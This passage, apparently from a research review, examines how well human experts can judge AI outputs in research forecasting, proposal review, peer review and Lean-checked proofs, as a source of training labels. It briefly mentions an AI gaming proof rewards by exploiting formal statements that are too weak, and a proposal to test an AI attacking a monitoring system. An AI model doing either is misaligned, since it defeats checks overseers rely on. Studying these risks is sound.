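If a developer used all of these answers as training labels, 82 would be right and 323 wrong, an accuracy of 20%. Keeping only the answers to questions rated 5 would leave 37 right and 12 wrong, an accuracy of 76%, but would discard 356 labels, 45 of them correct. Including the questions rated 4 as well would give 66 right answers and 90 wrong ones, an accuracy of 42%. Only 49 answers were to questions rated 5, so the true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 62% to 85%.

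Filtering by confidence can also make near-chance labels useful. If researchers label 1,000 two-option questions with 55% accuracy, and they are equally accurate on every question and make independent errors, the labels carry about 7 bits of information. If they are instead right on 90% of the 100 questions they mark as confident and on about 51% of the rest, their overall accuracy is still 55%, but the labels carry about 53 bits, almost all of it in the confident ones.

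The filter only works if people know when they are right, and the type of rating seems to matter a lot. The experts in *SciPredict* also rated their confidence in each answer, but accuracy rose only from 12% at the lowest confidence level to 30% at the highest, which they used for just 20 questions. They rated predictability once per question, apparently after seeing the notes, but that timing doesn't explain the difference between the two ratings. When they answered again with the notes, they were still right on only 33% of the questions where they were most confident.

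The large difference between the two ratings is surprising, because someone who considers a result easy to predict should usually be confident in their prediction. People may find it easier to assess how much is known about a topic than to notice a flaw in their own reasoning, but that is only a guess. A second study should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

Confidence predicted accuracy well for the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, but not for the programmers who judged assertions. A developer who filters judgments by confidence would therefore have to test the filter on questions with known answers, which may not exist for superhuman tasks.

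In one example from *SciPredict*, a physicist had to predict a measure of how much the number of protons varies between collisions of gold nuclei. The physicist rated the result as very predictable and answered 0.4, citing an earlier measurement from the same detector. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. If this example is typical, the filter mostly keeps questions that resemble past experiments. A developer could use those labels, but they would cover little of the research that goes well beyond existing results.

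### Combining the experts with AI models

Sehwag and colleagues gave the same questions to 15 AI models, which were right 14–26% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best without the notes, at 25.3%. The models' own ratings of confidence and predictability were nearly useless for picking out correct answers, because accuracy stayed around 20% whatever the rating.

On the 49 questions that experts rated most predictable, the experts were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On the other 356 questions, the experts were right only 12.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 23%. A developer who used the experts' answers for the first group and Gemini 3 Pro's for the rest would get about 29% right overall, four percentage points more than with Gemini 3 Pro alone.

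This is a better result than Xu and colleagues got when they used the model's confidence to decide which questions to pass to people. The experts seem to have had a better sense of what they knew than the models did. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, though. The researchers turned off web search to stop the models looking up the published results, whereas the physicist in the example cited particular figures from earlier papers. Newer models would probably do better.

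The experts' ratings also helped predict whether the models would be right. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 12.3% of the questions that experts rated least predictable and on 47.6% of those they rated most predictable. This suggests that experts who can't predict a result may still be able to tell developers which of an AI system's predictions deserve some trust.

### Other comparisons between models and experts

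In an earlier neuroscience study, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2025) showed human experts and language models two versions of a paper's abstract, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models did better than the experts. Wen and colleagues argue that this task is much easier than comparing two independent ideas, noting that even a small model, Llama 2 7B, was right more than 80% of the time after training.

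The rest of the abstract may also reveal the answer. Its authors already knew the results when they described the background and methods, so the altered results may not fit those descriptions. Someone could notice the mismatch without being able to predict the experiment's outcome from its design. The task therefore partly tests whether people can check a finished text for consistency, and success at it is weak evidence that experts can choose between proposals.

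More recent work confirms that the outcomes of AI research are at least partly predictable. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on a benchmark. A small model trained on past outcomes chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The 25 researchers judged different pairs, so the human and model scores are not directly comparable. But the result makes it less likely that the researchers failed only because the outcomes were unpredictable.

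AI models have also begun to outperform specialists at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each participant proposed experiments, read the results and decided what to try next, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Every participant had 40 hours on one specialised chip.

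The best human attempt on each problem used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

*TasteVal* measures how well people design experiments, which may differ from how well they judge someone else's. Even so, specialists may increasingly have to evaluate proposals from systems that are better at designing experiments than they are. *TasteVal* deliberately used problems that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, so a participant could correct a bad prediction by running another experiment. An overseer could do the same when experiments are this quick. If an experiment takes months, the overseer has to rely on the kind of forecast that the 25 researchers made when deciding whether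 to approve it.

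## Experts judging research proposals and papers

When AI safety researchers independently scored the same research proposals, two of them preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers may still have judged much better than chance, because two judges who each pick the better proposal 62% of the time would agree only about 53% of the time if their errors were independent.

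Nobody can check how often experts judge research proposals and papers correctly, because no experiment determines which of two projects is more worth doing. Even if someone carried out both, people would still have to judge which results mattered more. Studies of these judgments therefore usually measure how often experts agree with each other, unlike the forecasting studies, where experiments determined which idea worked better.

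### How much agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, that two judges each choose it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Their rate of agreement is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying out gives 2p² − 2p + 1 = a, and solving for p gives

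p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For 53% agreement, the square root is √0.06, or 0.245, and p is 0.62. For 68% agreement, it is √0.36, or 0.6, and p is 0.80. Two judges with 80% accuracy are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

| Accuracy of each judge | Guess-corrected score | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 50.5% |
| 62% | 0.24 | 53% |
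| 80% | 0.60 | 68% |
| 87% | 0.74 | 77% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

Correcting the agreement rate a for chance in the same way as accuracy p gives 2a − 1, which equals (2p − 1)², the square of the judges' guess-corrected score. Because of the squaring, a weak signal almost disappears when agreement is measured. Judges at the cutoff for near-chance supervision would agree on 50.5% of pairs, and it would take almost 40,000 independent comparisons to distinguish that from the 50% expected by chance.

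The equation has a second solution, in which the square root is subtracted. Judges who are wrong 62% of the time agree as often as judges who are right 62% of the time, so agreement alone cannot distinguish the two groups. However, training a model on the first group's labels would make it worse, while training it on the second group's would improve it.

Shared errors make the inference wrong more often. In the earlier example, evaluators are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, where something misleads them. Their average accuracy is 55%, but two of them agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts into an accuracy of 85%. If the judges come from the same group and work separately, shared errors can only raise the estimate, so apart from sampling error, the formula gives an upper limit on their average accuracy.

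### Scoring and discussing 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test in *TASTE* whether AI models could judge safety research as experienced researchers do, so they first had to collect the researchers' judgments. They started with 93 proposals people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have motivated these proposals and then wrote new proposals. Several rounds of selection left three short proposals for each of 45 questions. One proposed to test whether an AI model can attack a monitoring system more effectively if it has worked inside the system and noticed details such as response times.

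The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 (typical of a language model's ideas) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

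This design let Baig and colleagues compare each researcher with two others who had judged the same proposals but had not joined the same discussion. The table shows how often these researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better, excluding ties.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
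| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among researchers who were strongly confident afterwards and fell among the others, though most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The 68% agreement figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could be from about 56% to 80%, which implies an accuracy of between 67% and 89%. It is also the highest of the six figures for separate confidence levels, and the highest of several noisy figures tends to be an overestimate. The 53% figure is based on 370 comparisons and is consistent with any accuracy from 50% to about 70%.

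The 68% agreement is also between confident researchers and others who may not have been confident, so the two sides were probably not equally accurate. Corrected for guessing, the agreement is 0.36, which is the product of the two sides' guess-corrected accuracies. This result is equally consistent with both being right 80% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), with the confident researcher being right 90% of the time and the other 72.5% (0.8 × 0.45), or with the confident researcher always being right and the other being right 68% of the time (1 × 0.36).

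Discussion seems to have helped in a way that averaging the scores did not. When Baig and colleagues averaged confident researchers' initial scores with those of their discussion partners, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging.

Recordings of the discussions suggest why. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. But in 21%, they gave different weights to a project's importance, novelty and chances of success. If there is no correct way to weigh these, there may be no right answer against which to measure the judges' accuracy.

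### What the 77% measures

To build their test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They included pairs of proposals written for different questions, since everyone had used the same scale. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. Other researchers agreed with the preferences on 77% of the 85 pairs that they had not scored as ties.

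The researchers made about 540 comparisons between proposals for the same question (three pairs per question, 45 questions and four researchers per question), and the filter kept only 18 of them. The other 74 pairs in the test combined proposals from different questions. The 77% is how often researchers agree when one of them sees a large difference and is sure of it. On a typical pair, they agreed close to 50% of the time.

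Baig and colleagues treat the first researcher's preference as the right answer when they call the 77% an estimate of human accuracy. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, and that researcher and two others together supplied 79. The test therefore largely measures how well others can predict those three people's preferences.

The estimate also depends on how it is calculated. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores that could come from two different people, one of whom might score more harshly. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. When they chose at random which pairs containing overused proposals to drop, the estimate varied between 70% and 82%.

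The filter may still be useful to a developer, since it extracts consistent labels from judgments that hardly agreed. The specialists in *SciPredict* did something similar by rating how predictable each result was, but published experiments could confirm that their best labels were mostly right. Here the confident researchers may only have shared a preference. Five AI models judged which proposal in each pair was more novel, more feasible and more important. The researchers' preferences correlated positively with novelty (0.36 to 0.51), negatively with feasibility (−0.29 to −0.42) and only weakly with importance (0.07 to 0.23). If the AI ratings are roughly right, the researchers favoured original projects that would be difficult to complete. Either good judgment or a fashion in the field could explain their agreement.

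### Ten minutes per proposal

One objection is that the researchers had very little time. They spent 90 minutes reading 15 proposals and then 60 minutes discussing them, or six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. Someone deciding whether two people should spend four months on a project could reasonably want more time.

Baig and colleagues' other attempts support the objection. They had asked researchers to compare longer proposals, some by people and some by AI models, without recording confidence or holding discussions. Agreement was around 50%, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers would have needed more time and a discussion to give useful feedback. In December 2025, they also entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the real fellowship, without telling the people choosing. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody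 noticed that an AI model had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited time for review and partly to the quality of the models' ideas.

More time would probably fix some of the misreadings, but it would not settle disagreements about what matters. Overseers of automated research may not have more time. If a system writes a thousand proposals, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours.

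### AI models on the same pairs

Nineteen AI models took the test, and they agreed with the researchers' preferences 41% to 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best but was only narrowly above chance, and guessing could have produced any of the other models' scores. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but most models tested did not benefit in the same way.

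Part of the models' difficulty came from the question attached to each proposal. Although instructed to judge the idea itself, they often rewarded the proposal that answered the question more directly. On pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 31% of the time when it could see the question and 47% when it could not. On pairs written for different questions, it agreed with them 69% of the time when it could see the questions.

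These scores do not establish that the models are worse judges of research than people. The human figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, whereas the models worked alone, and researchers working alone had agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A model may also score badly because its taste differs from that of the three researchers who supplied most of the preferences. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, where experimental results determined the score, the best model outperformed the experts. But that test leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of what the researchers were judging here.

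### Journal editors rating research pitches

Unlike *TASTE*, a study of management research could compare agreement with accuracy, using journal prestige as an imperfect answer key. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) took 120 recent articles from 19 journals and divided the journals into four tiers of prestige, with 30 articles in each. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave the research question and theory but not the methods, results or authors. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members each read eight pitches and guessed the tiers.

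The experts hardly agreed on the tiers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.047, where 0 means people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. They agreed more on the order of the pitches, scoring 0.307 on a measure that counts a near miss as partial agreement. They seem to have had a similar rough idea of which pitches were better, but drew the lines between the tiers in different places.

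| Judges of the management pitches | Accuracy | Guess-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| One junior researcher | 31.7% | 0.09 |
| One expert | 36.2% | 0.15 |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% | 0.21 |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% | 0.22 |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% | 0.08 |
| Small AI model trained on past articles | 59.2% | 0.46 |

The formula for agreement is consistent with these results. With four options, as with two, the guess-corrected score is the square root of kappa if errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Here kappa is 0.047, which gives a score of 0.22, or 41% accuracy. One expert was right 36% of the time, a little below this upper limit, as we would expect if the experts shared some errors or the journal tier was a poor guide to the quality of some pitches.

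Reviewers of journal articles also tend not to agree with one another. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies that found a kappa of 0.17, which they describe as barely above chance. But if reviewers choose between two equally common verdicts, each could have a guess-corrected score of up to 0.41, or 71% accuracy, at that level of agreement. Each reviewer can therefore provide a useful signal even when agreement is low, as long as their errors are mostly independent.

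Experience, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which experts were right, so a developer could not have used these to choose the better labels. Asking the experts to compare pitches might have helped more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right tier for only 38.8% of pitches (0.18), but when shown two pitches side by side, it picked the one from the better journal 77.3% of the time (0.55). Many models rated nearly everything favourably, and six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, but this leniency does less harm in a comparison. Gong and colleagues did not test the experts on comparisons, but they might have improved too, since they agreed much more on the order of the pitches than on their tiers.

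Journal decisions are an imperfect answer key. They depend on methods and results that the raters could not see, and they reflect earlier reviewers' opinions. A model trained to predict these decisions, as the small one was on 4,479 past articles, learns the field's prejudices along with its knowledge. Still, thousands of unreliable reviews produced a record consistent enough for a model to learn from.

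### Comparing AI reviews with human ones

AI systems may already review whole papers better than experts do. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to review drafts before they are submitted to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

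Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper, one from the same instructions as the human reviewers and one with a specially written prompt and web access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review of each paper was better on the topics relevant to it. Former editors of major journals judged a sample. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors were told which reviews people had written.

The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer, because AI models may favour text by other AI models. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the result, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They did not test whether the AI's advice helped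 authors improve their papers more than the human reviewers' advice did.

Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to both kinds of judge, GPT-5.5 and the editors. He cites work arguing that AI models think alike, in which case GPT-5.5 may have preferred the AI's reviews because it would have made the same points. Rewriting the human reviews would not remove this bias, because it changes a review's wording but not its opinions. Li also argues that the editors had not read the papers as closely as the authors or reviewers had, so they could not really evaluate a review's scientific depth.

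The editors were much like the people in earlier experiments who checked an AI's answer without enough time or knowledge. They could see that a review was thorough, clear and polite, but they would have had to study the paper to know whether the review's central criticism was right. Their verdict is therefore better evidence of how reviews appear to an informed reader than of whether the reviews are correct. The lower rate of incorrect claims is more convincing, though a review can be accurate and still miss a paper's main flaw.

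Li prefers the opinion of people who know the paper well. He concludes that authors and reviewers generally rate human reviews higher, but the surveys he cites have mixed results. Lemberger and colleagues found that authors preferred human reviews except for clarity and politeness. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors at a large AI conference that had added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. These authors preferred the AI review on more criteria than they preferred the human ones. Their main complaints about the AI were weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity.

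Authors are not neutral either, since they may prefer whichever review would mean less work for them, as Li acknowledges. King and Worthington also mention two comparisons with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, but two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI's reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

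### Finding errors planted in papers

Experimenters can avoid some of these disputes by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers find. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Those who replied each commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

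Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors (*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, 2008). The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. Some then received training, but it had little effect, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. The error they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with less than 40% of the others.

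A reviewer can miss most of the nine major errors planted in a paper and still correctly reject it. If reviewers had an independent 29% chance of noticing each error, only about 5% of them would miss all nine, while 71% would miss the error in a paper that had just one. Papers with many planted errors therefore make reviewers look more reliable at rejecting bad work than they would be if each paper had a single serious flaw.

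Adding reviewers helps more when they notice different errors. Three reviewers who each found 29% of the errors independently would together find 64%. The real gain is probably smaller, since some errors are obvious and nearly everyone misses others. Like the tests of code review, these experiments included no sound papers, so a reviewer who criticised everything would score well.

In a 2026 study, Brian and colleagues planted errors in clinical trials to see who could find more of them. Li agrees that spotting errors is a strength of AI, which fits the results for code, where the best AI reviewer caught 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. But Li argues that the exercise has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. A planted error has a definite place in the text, and someone could describe it before the review began. A reviewer may instead need to recognise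 that an experiment addresses the wrong question, or that its result would not matter even if it were true. Flaws of that kind are harder to plant, and experts may disagree about whether they are there.

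## Mathematicians checking AI proofs and calculations

In September 2026, Anthropic sent two computer scientists an algorithm that one of its AI models had found while working on another problem. The algorithm disproved two assumptions that researchers in their field had relied on for decades. The scientists had tried a similar approach without success, but within weeks they understood the algorithm well enough to simplify and extend it.

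Mathematics is the most favourable case for human oversight because each step of a proof either follows from what came before or doesn't, whereas the value of a research proposal is partly a matter of taste. Someone who could never have found a proof may therefore still be able to check it. Counterexamples are often the easiest results to check. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced one to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a set of polynomial formulas has an inverse. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes the counterexample as a plain list of polynomials that any mathematician can verify by hand. They only need to confirm that the formulas meet the conjecture's condition and that two different inputs give the same output.

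### An algorithm that two specialists could follow

The algorithm Anthropic sent out concerns two textbook problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Nobody had lowered either exponent, and researchers assumed that nobody could. They used these assumptions, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

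*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible (about 1% for a list of a million numbers, ignoring overheads), but any reduction refutes the hypotheses. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, writing 16 million tokens without human input.

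The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only a small share of the entries in the result matter. It uses a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 but skips the operations that affect only unwanted entries, and the proof shows that few operations remain. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of multiplication problem, as evidence that the multiplication was hard. Now that there is a fast algorithm for it, the same conversions make 3SUM and shortest paths easier to solve.

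Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the core of the algorithm but presented it differently and changed its numerical settings. They replaced one of the model's conversions with published ones. They also derived a version that answers requests for single entries as they arrive, and used it to refute parts of three more conjectures. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

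This is good evidence that experts can check a result they could not find, but the conditions were favourable. The proof combined parts that specialists already knew, and two leading specialists checked it. They used the public version of Claude to help check mathematical details. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. The Lean check covers the new exponents but not the version for single entries or the three further conjectures, which still depend on the authors' own checking.

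### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the definition of an even number, which lets us write the numbers as 2j and 2k. Their sum, 2j + 2k, equals 2(j + k) by a rule of arithmetic, and this is even by the same definition. A relatively small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. It rejects the proof if any step fails, even if that step looks plausible to a reader. Proofs can also use results from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over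 100,000 definitions.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI models can now do the translation. According to Hales, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long and took 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

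People can know that a formal proof is valid without following the argument, but they still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they meant and that the checks ran properly.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero lies on one particular line, apart from the negative even numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions, which Alpöge did not publish, ran to more than 250,000 pages. One person reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to read that much.

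The next day, the developers and users of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they report that it met four criteria. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had proposed these criteria eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

The formal statement has to be right. Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it. It is the claim that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign it a value. People had settled on this statement before the AI's proof existed, so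 nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules that compiled.

Code that compiles may still prove the wrong theorem, because a changed definition or an extra assumption somewhere in millions of lines could make a different result look like the intended one. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that isolates the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Sutherland also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

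Finally, the checker itself could be faulty. Lean had a bug of this kind earlier in 2026, so the communities ran several checkers written by different programmers on the exported proof. Two of these checkers have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

These checks did not give anyone an understanding of the argument. The Chinese news site 科学网, in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects mathematicians to need considerable time to absorb the proof. It also says the certification covers the classical hypothesis but not the generalized version that Alpöge announced. The certificate is enough for a training label of "right" or "wrong", but it is much less help to someone who wants to know why the result is true or where else the method might work.

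### Formal statements that mean something else

Buzzard gives an example of a subtly wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. He writes this in two lines of Lean, using the type for natural numbers. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

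This mistake would be noticed, because any attempt to prove the false statement would fail. A statement that is easier to prove than intended is more dangerous. Suppose a developer wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but writes only that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition. If training rewards an AI system for accepted proofs, the system could learn to exploit such gaps, and the checker would approve all of those proofs.

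Mathematicians who know Lean would quickly spot the error in Buzzard's two lines. Other statements are much longer, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions they need. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. An AI system has also proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. A mistaken definition would often have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

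A paper can also come with valid Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the main result was certain.

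These cases show how people can go wrong, but not how often they do. In the closest measurement from the earlier studies, programmers judging assertions, which are also short formal statements, had a discrimination of only 0.23. Lean experts with more time should do much better, but the programmers also missed errors like the one in Buzzard's example. These cases also leave open whether most important tasks can be stated precisely in formal terms.

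### Proofs in ordinary prose

Without proof-checking software, people have to follow the argument themselves. In 2003, Annie Selden and John Selden reported on eight undergraduates who judged four student-written arguments for a simple theorem about multiples of three. At first, 46% of their judgments were right, slightly below chance. After they had reflected on the arguments and answered an interviewer's questions, 81% were right.

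Only one of the four arguments was a valid proof, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%. The final accuracy is compatible with discrimination anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The study is tiny, but the improvement suggests that people's accuracy on a first reading can greatly understate their ability to judge proofs, even when they are given no new information about the subject.

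In 2013, Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Those who had accepted it usually did not change their minds after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They probably disagreed partly because they had different standards for how much a proof must spell out. If so, some of the conflicting verdicts were not mistakes, and the level of agreement would understate the mathematicians' accuracy, as it can with research proposals.

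AI proofs of research problems are harder to judge. In the First Proof exercise, which began in February 2026, Mohammed Abouzaid and colleagues published ten research questions whose answers they had kept private. Most of the experts consulted judged that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia had solved six of them, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI first thought its model's attempt at another question was probably correct, then concluded it was wrong after other mathematicians examined it. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate of human error, and disagreement between graders does not show which of them was right.

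Published proofs also contain errors that expert readers have missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument that forms part of the classification, and had to use a different argument. About a hundred mathematicians had written the original proof of the classification over several decades. OpenAI has retracted three of its papers without Lean code, less than 1% of them, because of a sign error. Only about a month had passed, so more errors may surface.

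AI assistance also seems to help with prose proofs. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. A reader who knows which step to doubt can concentrate on a few pages, although someone still has to check whether each reported problem is real.

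Long calculations pose a similar difficulty. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that experts often have to work through a solution in detail themselves before they can spot its errors. Checking such calculations may take almost as much work as producing the answer.

### Experts whose own answers were wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics whose answers they already knew. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Solving the problems requires adapting known methods to new cases, but no breakthrough is needed. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess and that a computer can mark.

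OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's.

Chandra and colleagues do not give the number of corrections, but each one moved the score by two points. If there were five, the original answer key would have given Astra 88% instead of 98%, and five of its six apparent mistakes would have been human errors. The specialists could still recognise the right answer once the disagreement showed them where to look. This is more encouraging for oversight than their initial error rate, because an overseer can also redo a calculation when an AI system disagrees with it.

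Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found errors on a larger scale. In four collections of physics questions, they identified 250 on which the original marking had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Physicists then reviewed these questions in their own subfields.

| What the physicists concluded | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 143 |
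| The automatic grader had rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| The model was wrong | 12 |

Some grading errors were trivial. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The faulty questions are more relevant to human judgment. One of the four collections was a set of 202 physics questions that experts had written for Humanity's Last Exam. The physicists reviewed the 98 on which every attempt had been marked wrong and judged 86 of them faulty. Some had wrong answers, and others left out an assumption that a solver would need.

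After Ansari and colleagues removed those 86 questions, the model's score on this exam rose from 47% to 79%. Most of that rise came from removing questions the model had missed. If it had scored nothing on the 86, removing them alone would have raised its score to 82%. The corrected score therefore depends on whether the physicists were right about the faults. They saw the model's responses during the review, so a persuasive but wrong derivation could have influenced them.

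A fifth collection, on condensed matter physics, avoids part of this problem because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model got right. They repaired 29 and removed only one. The model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

### How errors in the answer key change the scores
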